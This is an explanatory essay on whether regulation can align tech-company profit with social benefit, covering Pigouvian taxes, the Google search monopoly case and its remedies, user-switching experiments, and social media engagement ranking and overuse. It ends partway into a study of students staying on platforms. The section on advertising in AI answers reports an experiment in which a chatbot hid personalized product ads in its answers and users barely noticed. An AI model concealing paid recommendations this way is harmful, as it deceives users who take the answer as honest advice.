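# Can regulation make profit compatible with socially beneficial AI, and who gets the gains?

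## What does it mean for profit and social benefit to agree?

Private companies run the most widely used search engines, social networks and AI models to make money. Economists usually say that the pursuit of profit also serves everyone else if companies pay for the harm they cause, customers know what they are buying, and rivals can take those customers away. When one of these conditions fails, a government can try to restore it with taxes, rules, lawsuits or competition law. Who ends up with the money is a separate question, because a company can behave well and still leave nearly all the gains with its shareholders. Users can also get a bargain from a company that harms other people.

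### The invisible hand and its conditions

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that an invisible hand leads people who pursue their own gain to serve the interest of the nation. Stiglitz (1991) points out in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* that Smith used the phrase only once in the book. Economists have spent much of the time since 1776 working out when Smith's claim is true.

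Companies seeking profit can benefit society without intending to. A company makes money by selling something for more than it costs to produce, and buyers pay only if they think it is worth the price. Profit is therefore some evidence that the product is worth more than the resources that went into it. A rival that can make the product better or more cheaply takes customers, which pushes costs and prices down.

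In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu gave the claim its modern form, as a theorem. Under certain conditions a competitive economy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. This is a weak standard. An economy in which one person owns everything can meet it, since any sharing would make that person worse off. The theorem also depends heavily on its conditions, and technology companies fit several of them poorly.

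One condition is that there are no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed although they had no part in the sale of the model. Externalities can also be good. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, stress that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible but do not collect the profit from them. A profit-seeking AI developer may therefore cause too much harm and also do too little useful research.

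Buyers also have to be well informed and able to act on what they know. Economists use the word internality for a harm that people do to themselves and fail to weigh when they choose, because they are misinformed or have weak self-control. For example, someone opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and is still watching at one. The company earns advertising revenue from those two hours whether or not the viewer regrets them the next morning.

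Finally, companies have to face competition. A company has market power when it can charge more, or offer something worse, than it could if its customers had a good alternative. Dalgleish (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 2024 judgment in which US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google is a monopolist with 89.2% of the market for general search. AI may also end up with little competition. Bryan and Teodoridis relay economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that large models cost so much to create that only a few firms will be able to compete.

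Economists used to treat market failures as isolated faults with modest remedies, such as a fine for pollution or a toll for congestion. Stiglitz thinks they are everywhere. Bruce Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect and some markets are missing, the economy is generally inefficient, even compared with what a government with the same imperfect information could achieve. Stiglitz suggests that the invisible hand may not exist. The Greenwald-Stiglitz result is a strong reason not to presume that an unregulated market is efficient, but a weaker reason to trust any particular regulation, because a government may be unable to find a better policy even when one exists.

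### Counting the gains

Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot subscription but would pay up to $50. The $30 difference is consumer surplus, the most users would be willing to pay for something minus what they do pay. Serving this user costs the company $12, which leaves a profit of $8. Suppose the service also does $3 of harm to other people. Total surplus is all benefits minus all costs, whoever receives or bears them, so here it is $35 ($30 plus $8, minus $3).

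Subtracting the $12 and the $3 from the $50 of value gives the same $35 without using the price. A higher price moves money from the user to the company but doesn't change the total, as long as the user still buys. At $60 the user cancels, and the whole $35 is lost. Because market power can raise prices enough to lose such sales, economists object to it even when they don't mind who gets the money.

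Profit has two parts. The normal return is the profit, adjusted for risk, that is just enough to make an investment worthwhile. Economic rent is any profit above that. Say a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and its investors need an average of $1 billion a year to make that worth doing. If the centre earns $3 billion a year, $2 billion looks like rent, and in principle a government could tax it without discouraging the investment. But adjusting for risk can change that conclusion. If three companies each build such a centre and two of them earn nothing, the survivor's $3 billion is only a normal return on the three investments taken together. Very high profits at a successful technology company are therefore weaker evidence of rent than they appear.

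### A worked example

A company makes a product worth $10 to its user. The product costs $6 to make and does $5 of harm to bystanders. A safer design would cost $8 and do $1 of harm. Assume the company can charge the full $10 for either design, and that the costs already include a normal return, so any profit is rent.

The harmful design earns $4 and the safer one $2, so the company picks the harmful one, even if nobody there is wicked or mistaken. Total surplus is $10 − $6 − $5 = −$1, so the world would be better off without the product. The safer design would produce a surplus of $10 − $8 − $1 = $1.

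More competition wouldn't fix this. If rivals enter with the same two designs, the price falls towards $6, and a company that offers only the safer design at $8 finds no customers unless users will pay extra to protect bystanders. Users now get the $4 that used to be profit, but the bystanders still lose $5.

A tax equal to the harm would change the company's choice. *Toward a Pigouvian State* (Masur and Posner 2015) sets out the standard case for this remedy, called a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou. If pollution does $100 of harm per unit, the polluter pays $100 per unit, and so pollutes only when the activity is worth more than the damage. In the example, the company would owe $5 on each harmful product and $1 on each safer one. Its profit would become −$1 on the harmful design and $1 on the safer design, so it would switch. Profit and social benefit would then agree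 in the sense that the company and society would rank the two designs the same way, because each design's after-tax profit would equal its total surplus.

The tax has to depend on how much harm each design does. With a flat tax of $3 on every unit, the harmful design would still make $1 and the safer one would lose $1, so the company would keep selling the harmful design and the government would collect revenue from it. A tax on harm to others also does nothing about internalities. Suppose the user pays $10 for something that, on reflection, is worth only $7 to them. The safer design still earns $1 after tax, but total surplus is $7 − $8 − $1 = −$2.

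Governments have three tools besides taxes on harm. Direct rules require or forbid particular conduct, so a regulator could ban the harmful design. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and a company that expects to pay $5 in damages has the same reason to switch as one that expects a $5 tax. Competition law forbids price-fixing, blocks some mergers and restrains monopolies. It deals with market power and mostly doesn't address externalities.

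Masur and Posner prefer taxes to direct rules because officials need less information to set them. To set the tax, officials need to know the harm from each design ($5 and $1). To write the right rule, they also need to know what each design costs and what the product is worth to its users. Most economists agree with this reasoning, but American regulators almost never act on it. Masur and Posner found no case of the Environmental Protection Agency, or any other federal agency, ordering a Pigouvian tax. They also concede that someone still has to value the harm, which is much harder when experts disagree about how dangerous a technology is.

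Bryan and Teodoridis argue that the choice of regulatory tool should depend on what regulators know. In principle, they say, bans, withdrawal from the market and liability can all align a company's incentives with society's. But a rule can't address a product its drafters haven't imagined, and the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages and never used the term "large language model". Liability requires less foresight, but a developer that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit will innovate too little, while one that pays for none of the harm has a strong incentive to race to market.

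### Who gets the proceeds

Several of these tools can produce the safer design, but they differ in who ends up with the money. The table shows the worked example in six cases, assuming that liability fully compensates the bystanders.

| Case | Company | Users | Government | Bystanders | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful design, price $10 | $4 | $0 | $0 | −$5 | −$1 |
| Harmful design, competition cuts the price to $6 | $0 | $4 | $0 | −$5 | −$1 |
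| Safer design, direct rule, price $10 | $2 | $0 | $0 | −$1 | $1 |
| Safer design, tax on harm, price $10 | $1 | $0 | $1 | −$1 | $1 |
| Safer design, full liability, price $10 | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| Safer design, tax on harm, competition cuts the price to $9 | $0 | $1 | $1 | −$1 | $1 |

The company's behavior and the total surplus are the same in the last four rows. Under a direct rule, the company keeps $2 and the bystanders bear the remaining harm. Under a tax, the government collects a dollar that it may or may not pass on to the bystanders. Under liability, the bystanders have no net loss. With competition, the company's last dollar goes to its users.

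A policy can also share the gains without making the safer design more profitable than the harmful one. A 50% tax on profit, with nothing else changed, would leave the company $2 from the harmful design and $1 from the safer one. The public would get a share of the proceeds, but the company would go on making the harmful product. People who want AI companies to behave better may be allies of those who want them to pay more, but the two goals need different policies.

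Economic theory offers a reason for treating efficiency and fairness separately. According to the second of the welfare theorems that Arrow and Debreu formalised, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then leaving the market alone. Stiglitz notes that, on this view, a government that dislikes concentrated wealth can use redistributive taxes instead of taking over firms. But the theorem requires lump-sum transfers, whose size depends on nothing that people can change. Actual taxes depend on things like earnings and investment, which people do change in response, so Stiglitz doubts that efficiency and fairness can be separated so neatly. A tax on rent alone is an exception, because it takes none of the return needed to attract the investment.

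### What a company owes when the rules fall short

In *A Friedman doctrine*, a newspaper essay that still frames the debate, Friedman (1970) argued that managers should not choose the safer design even if no tax, rule or lawsuit corrects the harm. He reasoned that executives work for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. A manager who picks the safer design gives up $2 of other people's money for a public purpose, which Friedman counted as taxation by someone no voter chose. An owner who runs the business may make the same choice freely, since the money is the owner's own. Friedman also doubted that executives know how to solve social problems. He rejected the objection that these problems are too urgent to wait for politics, replying that the people who raise it have failed to persuade a majority and want to go around it.

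This makes the outcome depend heavily on the rules. Friedman's formula requires "open and free competition without deception or fraud", which rules out some market power and some misinformed buying. He left harm to bystanders largely to government. If the government has set the right tax, a manager who follows Friedman chooses the safer design, but otherwise the manager keeps producing a total surplus of −$1. Friedman accepted that some tasks can't avoid politics, but in the essay he worries far more about what officials will do than about what they will fail to do.

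In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept Friedman's premise that a company should serve its shareholders, but argue that shareholders care about more than money. People who buy electric cars or pay more for free-range chicken don't stop caring about the environment or animal welfare when they buy shares. Friedman could answer that the company should earn the money and let shareholders give it away as they choose. Hart and Zingales accept this for corporate charity, where a shareholder can make the same gift personally, but reject it when the same decision produces both the profit and the damage. In the worked example, the harmful design earns shareholders an extra $2 but does an extra $4 of harm, which they may be unable to undo by spending the $2.

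Their model yields a test for how a shareholder would vote. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the shareholder gives to a dollar of harm to strangers compared with a dollar of profit. The shareholder votes for the cleaner option when

λ > (extra profit from the dirtier option) ÷ (extra harm from the dirtier option).

In the worked example the ratio is $2 ÷ $4, so anyone who gives strangers a weight above 1/2 votes for the safer design. Hart and Zingales use a company that can earn $150 while doing $60 of damage, or $100 while doing none. The ratio there is $50 ÷ $60, so only people who give strangers a weight above 5/6 vote to avoid the damage.

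Hart and Zingales want shareholders to actually vote because takeovers can push companies away from what most shareholders would choose. Suppose a company committed to the safer design is worth $2 per unit sold. A bidder who cares only about money can offer $3, threaten to buy out any holdouts for less, and switch to the design that earns $4. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell won't determine whether the takeover succeeds, and so sells, even if most of them would have voted against the switch. Nobody profits from doing the reverse, because it would mean paying $4 for a company and making it worth $2. They call the result "amoral drift", though they grant that changes in American takeover law have weakened it. In *The New Corporate Governance*, they later pointed to a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it at the expense of market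 value.

Shareholder voting is only a partial remedy. It does nothing if most shareholders care little about the harm. A company that restrains itself may also lose the market to a rival that does more harm, and Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do damage that somebody else would otherwise do. AI developers who fear losing a race face the same question.

Other critics think the problem is the business itself. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook make their money by extracting massive amounts of data about human behaviour, and that this business leads to the loss of privacy and the spread of disinformation. On this account, the companies have no safer design that a tax could push them to adopt. Zuboff holds that regulating the business can't produce the results people want, and that democracies should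 abolish the underlying operations and reinvent them. In the interview *The goal is to automate us* (2019), Zuboff compared demanding privacy from these companies to asking Henry Ford to make each Model T by hand.

Part of this disagreement is about quantities. If every profitable version of a business does more harm than good, a tax equal to the harm would close the business, and Pigou and Zuboff would agree on the outcome. The larger part is about whether anyone could set such a tax. Some of the harms that concern Zuboff, such as harm to democratic government, have no agreed price, and Masur and Posner note that people on the left often dislike Pigouvian taxes because they put prices on things of intrinsic value. Zuboff also argues that economic concentration gives companies governing power, so they help decide which rules they face. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly argues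 that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society. The worked example can't address these objections because it assumes a government that can measure the harm and is free to tax it.

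## Does the search business serve its users, and has regulation improved it?

A search engine serves users, who search for free, and advertisers, who pay to appear beside the results. Google's founders, Brin and Page, saw a conflict between these groups' interests before they had a company. Their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described Google as a research prototype at Stanford University and included an appendix on advertising and "mixed motives". One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page pointed out that a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. They expected search engines funded by advertising to favor advertisers over users, and they warned that even experts would find the bias hard to spot.

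Google started selling advertisements in 2000 anyway. Whether the founders' fear came true depends on how those advertisements earn money and whether users would leave if the results got worse.

### How a search earns money

Most searches earn nothing directly. Google generally shows advertisements only when a query suggests that the user wants to buy something, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the monopoly case described below. Advertisers bid in advance on words that users might type, and the search engine runs an automatic auction when someone types them.

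In the standard version of this auction, the search engine multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click, and ranks the advertisers by the result. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks. The price is the lowest bid that would have kept the advertiser in its position:

price per click = (next advertiser's bid × next advertiser's chance of a click) ÷ own chance of a click.

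Suppose three companies bid on "running shoes".

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Clicks per 100 searches | Bid × clicks | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shop | $4 | 5 | $20 | 1 | $2.40 |
| Department store | $6 | 2 | $12 | 2 | $4.00 |
| Sandal maker | $2 | 4 | $8 | 3 | a minimum price |

The running shop wins although the department store bid more, because runners are likelier to click on it. At $2.40 for each of five clicks, the top position earns the search engine $12 per 100 searches. If the search engine ranked by bid alone, the department store would take the top position at the running shop's bid of $4, and two clicks would bring in only $8. Here the search engine makes more money by showing people something they want. (Google's actual formula has more ingredients, such as the quality of the page behind the advertisement.)

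But the auction only compares advertisements with each other. If the best answer is an unpaid link, the search engine earns nothing when the user clicks on it. It can earn more by putting more advertisements above the unpaid links, or by making the two harder to tell apart. The Justice Department notes that text advertisements already resemble unpaid links. Brin and Page had seen this problem too, and wrote that users need fewer advertisements when the search engine is better.

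Some advertising also gives users very little. Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues studied competitive poaching, in which a business buys advertisements on searches for a rival's brand name. Google has allowed this since 2004, and companies respond by bidding on their own names. A hotel may then pay Google for a click from a guest who typed in the hotel's name and would have found it anyway. That payment moves money to Google and creates nothing of value. But poaching can also help users, for example by showing a guest a cheaper room next door.

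### How Google kept its position

Competition at first made Google serve its users. Vaheesan (2026), a severe critic of the company, grants in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that it beat AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos in the late 1990s with a clean page and excellent results. Google handled 80% of American searches by 2009, and by 2020 it handled nearly 90% overall and nearly 95% on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%.

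The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over how it held on to that share. In August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained two monopolies, in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with it. The case centered on contracts under which Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion a year to make it the exclusive default, the search engine a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

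Mehta found that the contracts closed off about half of the search market to rivals, leaving them with fewer of the queries and clicks that help a search engine work out which results are useful. Better results attract more users, who bring in more advertising revenue, which can pay for more default positions. A rival without defaults therefore improves more slowly and earns less to bid with. Mehta also found that Google charged advertisers more for text advertisements than a competitive market would have allowed. Advertisers probably passed some of this extra cost on to their customers.

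Google replies that it won the contracts by being better. It argued on appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported. The Justice Department answers that even the company with the best product may not use exclusive contracts to keep rivals from competing.

Google's payments of $26 billion a year to be the default search engine are hard to explain if people would choose it anyway. Much of that money is probably economic rent, which the contracts passed to Apple, Samsung and other distributors. Users received a share only to the extent that the money made phones and browsers cheaper or better.

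### What the court ordered and what it refused

Mehta chose the remedies on 2 September 2025 and entered a final judgment on 5 December. The judgment bans exclusive contracts and limits default contracts to one year (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Google must also give qualified competitors information from its web index and some data on what users search for and click on. It must supply these competitors with search results and text advertisements to show on their own sites. A five-member technical committee helps the government enforce the judgment over six years.

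In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta rejected the government's requests to make Google sell its Chrome browser, to require screens on which users choose a search engine, and to ban all payments to distributors. Google may therefore keep paying Apple, provided the contract isn't exclusive.

Mehta rejected a ban on Google's payments to distributors mainly because it would hurt the companies that receive them. Vaheesan is unpersuaded because Apple, Samsung and Verizon would surely manage without the money. The Justice Department has appealed the decision not to ban the payments, arguing that Mehta should first have asked whether competition could recover without a ban. It quotes his concession that distributors will tend to stay with Google because Google can pay the most.

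However, a ban on payments for default placement might not work as its supporters hope. If Apple kept Google as the default without being paid, Google would keep the same users and save billions of dollars. The ban would help rivals only if distributors picked another search engine or let users choose, and if users then didn't switch back to Google.

### Why people stay with Google

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available test of what users would do. In March and April 2024, the researchers recruited Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches.

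The researchers randomly assigned Google users to groups. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it, which removed the effort of switching. Only 1.2% chose Bing.

The researchers offered people in another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of those offered $10 switched. After the two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. That is about 19% of everyone offered $10, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying Bing first. Of those who chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

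A third group received $10 to switch for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Two months later, 46% of those who had taken the money were still using Bing. When the researchers asked people in this group why, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

Google's market share has several causes. Most people prefer Google, and a quarter of its users wouldn't switch to Bing for two weeks even if paid $25. But many have a low opinion of a rival they have hardly used, and others never look at the search engine setting. Google says competition is one click away. Switching does take little effort, but the claim is misleading because many people know little about the alternatives.

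The experiment also tested how much the quality of results affects people's choice of search engine. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of the unpaid results on each page, putting the worst first. They noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues also quote the 2024 ruling on Google's internal experiments, which suggested that a significant fall in quality wouldn't cost Google significant revenue. For users, this is the most worrying evidence in the case, because if people rarely leave when results get worse, a search engine has little financial reason to limit advertising or spend heavily on better results.

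The researchers then used a model based on the experiment to predict what different policies would do.

| Policy | Effect on market shares | Effect on consumer surplus, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every obstacle (effort, inattention, wrong beliefs) | Bing rises from 11% to 24% | +$6 |
| Choice screen when Chrome is installed | Bing gains 1.3 points | small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | −$73 |
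| Bing as the default, then a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | about zero |
| Give Bing Google's search and click data | almost none | almost none |

Mehta's refusal to order choice screens looks reasonable on these numbers, because the screens would change little. Making a rival the default would have a large effect, but it would leave many people using a search engine they like less. The delayed choice screen, which neither American nor European regulators have adopted, is the most interesting option because it lets people try Bing before they decide.

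The experiment behind these estimates left out phones, where Google's share is highest and many of its default contracts apply. Its participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall. The model also leaves out harm to advertisers and any extra investment that stronger competition might bring, so $6 is not the full cost of Google's dominance. Nor does it measure what search itself is worth to users, which is far more. Microsoft supplied data for the study and once employed three of its authors, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

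### Europe's choice screens and shared data

The European Union has required choice screens on Android phones since a 2018 competition decision, and the Digital Markets Act, which sets standing rules for the largest platforms, extended the requirement to Chrome. Allcott and colleagues cite Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), who found that the European screens had small effects on market shares, consistent with the 1.2% in the American experiment. Google still has more than 90% of the European market, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

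The act also requires Google to share search data with rivals, but this achieved almost nothing in the first two years. Google's initial offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded providers of AI chatbots that search the web, and the Commission reports no meaningful uptake. In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed instructions that require Google to remove names, account details and queries containing rare terms, and to place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Providers of chatbots with search functions may apply for the data but may not use it to train general-purpose AI models.

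The Commission's pricing rules normally let Google charge the extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital used, capped at Google's average cost of capital. This is close to a normal return as defined earlier, so Google usually can't earn rent by selling access.

Regulators in the US and Europe have therefore relied on data sharing, although Allcott and colleagues predict that it would have little effect. They estimate that if Bing had Google's data, users would click on 24.8% of its results pages, up from 23.5%. They call this part of their work speculative, and Judge Mehta reached a different view after hearing the evidence at trial. He found that the contracts had steadily widened Google's lead in data.

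Part of the gap may come from looking at different rivals. The researchers estimate that each doubling of data improves results by about the same amount. Bing already has a lot of data, so it needs only a few doublings to match Google's. A new company needs many more and would gain more from sharing. The remedy could therefore do little for Bing but still help a newcomer, if the newcomer can also persuade people to try it. Sharma is more hopeful and thinks the American remedies can work even if Google remains dominant.

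### Did the remedies come in time?

The American contract limits took effect on 3 February 2026, more than five years after the government sued. Data sharing is taking longer. Rivals were expected to receive data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The first three members of the technical committee started full work on 30 March, and the report describes them setting up a legal entity and looking for a head of human resources. In mid-August the parties were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff. Europe's timetable is similar, with prices for the data due by January 2027.

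Higher courts may still overturn the American judgment. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the department filed its final brief.

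A separate case over Google's tools for buying and selling display advertisements has had a similar result. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had coerced website publishers into using its software, and in September 2026 she declined to make Google sell any of the business.

The judgment came too late for the search rivals of the 2010s. A data licence in 2027 does nothing for a company that couldn't get onto phones in 2015. The judgment also returns no money to the advertisers who overpaid, and Google keeps the profits it earned in the meantime unless private lawsuits recover some of them. A company that expects to keep such profits for a decade before a court intervenes has little reason to avoid the conduct.

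The remedies may be early enough to affect AI assistants. Chatbots became serious competitors to search engines during the case, and Mehta wrote the judgment to cover them. Google cannot make exclusive deals for its own AI products, and companies such as OpenAI can qualify for its search data. But Mehta also cited competition from AI as a reason for milder remedies, while the Justice Department sees it as a reason for stricter ones. The department warns that Google could use its search profits to buy the default position for AI assistants as well, before rivals can establish themselves.

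### Advertising in AI answers

AI assistants face a sharper form of the conflict that Brin and Page described. A search page shows several links and marks some as paid, but an assistant often gives a single answer in its own words, so a paid recommendation can look just like honest advice.

AI companies have made different choices about advertising. Google began placing advertisements in the AI summaries above its search results in 2024. OpenAI started testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans, and promised that advertisers would not influence the answers. That month, Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising.

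OpenAI's promise matters because users may be unable to check it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked personalized product advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and preferred the answers with hidden advertising to those without. Because the advertisements were concealed, the experiment doesn't show that labelled ones mislead people. It does suggest that a company could hide paid recommendations without annoying its users, and so without losing them to competitors. Preventing this would then require disclosure rules and inspectors who can look inside the system.

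For now, AI companies compete hard for users, and some promote their assistants as ad-free. Vaheesan recalls that Google similarly refused at first to track people to target advertisements, but changed course after it went public in 2004 and investors pressed it for new revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises while users still had several good assistants to choose from. Those promises will be harder to keep if investors want more revenue and most of the rival assistants are gone.

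## Why do social media companies profit from use that people regret?

Social media companies put advertisements between posts, so they can make money the whole time people are scrolling, whereas a search engine makes most of its money in the few seconds when someone is about to buy something. Social media companies gain from every extra minute, including those that users later wish they had spent asleep. The lost sleep is an internality, a harm that falls on the person who chose to keep scrolling. There is also some evidence that users make life worse for people who don't use social media, which is an externality.

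### How advertising shapes the feed

Suppose a company shows 40 advertisements an hour and advertisers pay $5 per thousand shown. Each hour of use brings in 20 cents, nearly all of it profit, because showing one more hour of posts costs very little. If a new design keeps 100 million people scrolling for ten more minutes a day, revenue rises by about $3.3 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year.

Software selects the posts that fill those minutes. Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The software removes illegal material, picks out some candidates and ranks them. This requires a goal that can be measured for each post, and "keep people entertained" is too vague, so companies train the software to predict engagement, meaning reactions they can record,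 such as likes, replies and time spent watching. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten of these, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

In a simplified version, the software multiplies the chance of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2. An insulting political post has a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.64 and goes to the top. Many of those replies may come from furious people, but the formula counts them the same as replies from delighted ones.

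Engineers test changes on random groups of users and tend to keep the changes that bring people back, so a product can end up making users angry even if nobody at the company wants that.

### Do users want what the software picks?

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

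Users preferred Twitter's selection to date order overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary. A gain of 0.06 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about two places.) For political tweets, they preferred date order by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's selection also contained more tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24.

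Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform, which advertising rewards, yet users barely preferred that timeline. The experiment captured a single point in time, before Twitter became X, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. But a newer study of 715 American X users, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), similarly describes engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values that users say they hold.

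Ranking by what users say they want would have its own problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets that way, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because the new order dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better. Still, a feed that satisfies its readers can be bad for everyone else.

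### How much use comes from weak self-control?

People who scroll for longer than they planned might just be enjoying themselves. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for behavior that would show whether this was so. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

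In the experiment, a randomly chosen group could set daily limits, after which the phone would block an app. In most cases, people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them until the end. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone happy with all their use would have no reason to do.

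The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less. They still used them 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Social media use is therefore habit-forming. This gives a company a reason to encourage use today even when that use earns little, because it leads people to use the apps more later.

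Allcott and colleagues used these results in a model to estimate that people would use the six kinds of app 31% less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Only 22 of those minutes come directly from the experiment with limits. The rest depend on assumptions about how habits build up, so the 31% is less certain than the experimental results. The estimate also includes web browsing, which people do for many reasons. Most other assumptions they tried gave larger estimates.

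The amount of overuse varies widely between people. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the typical loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents for each hour of overuse. For all 254 million American social media users, that comes to $20.3 billion a year.

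This is a lot of money, but the same brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. On these figures, people use too much of something that is still well worth having. A tax on every hour of use would help some users but only cost the others money. Allcott and colleagues prefer tools that people choose to use, and suggest requiring companies to prompt users to set limits.

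Most phones and large platforms already offer time limits, but these are hidden in settings menus, and users can usually dismiss them immediately. A company that depends on advertising has little reason to improve them, because an effective limit reduces the time in which it can show users ads.

### Does quitting make people happier?

In an experiment with nearly 1,700 Facebook users, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid a random group to quit for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). People who quit spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their overall well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less than they had before it.

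Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran a far larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave for $25 a week. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest got $25 for staying away for one week. Before and after, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

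The emotional state of people who left Facebook for longer improved by 0.060 standard deviations compared with the others, and that of people who left Instagram for longer improved by 0.041. The Instagram result could be due to chance, given how many other outcomes the researchers tested. The average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect. Eight of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication.

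These small effects are evidence against the idea that Facebook makes the typical adult miserable. They are weaker evidence about social media as a whole, because people who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who quit Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and it covered only adults over a few weeks. The researchers found signs of a larger Instagram effect among women aged 18 to 24, but they hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs a separate test.

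There is a further reason why such experiments might miss something. Each participant quit while nearly everyone they knew stayed.

### Why people stay on platforms they dislike

A student may be on Instagram only because other students are. To measure this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). They asked each active user to consider leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions, and promised to carry out some of the choices for real money.

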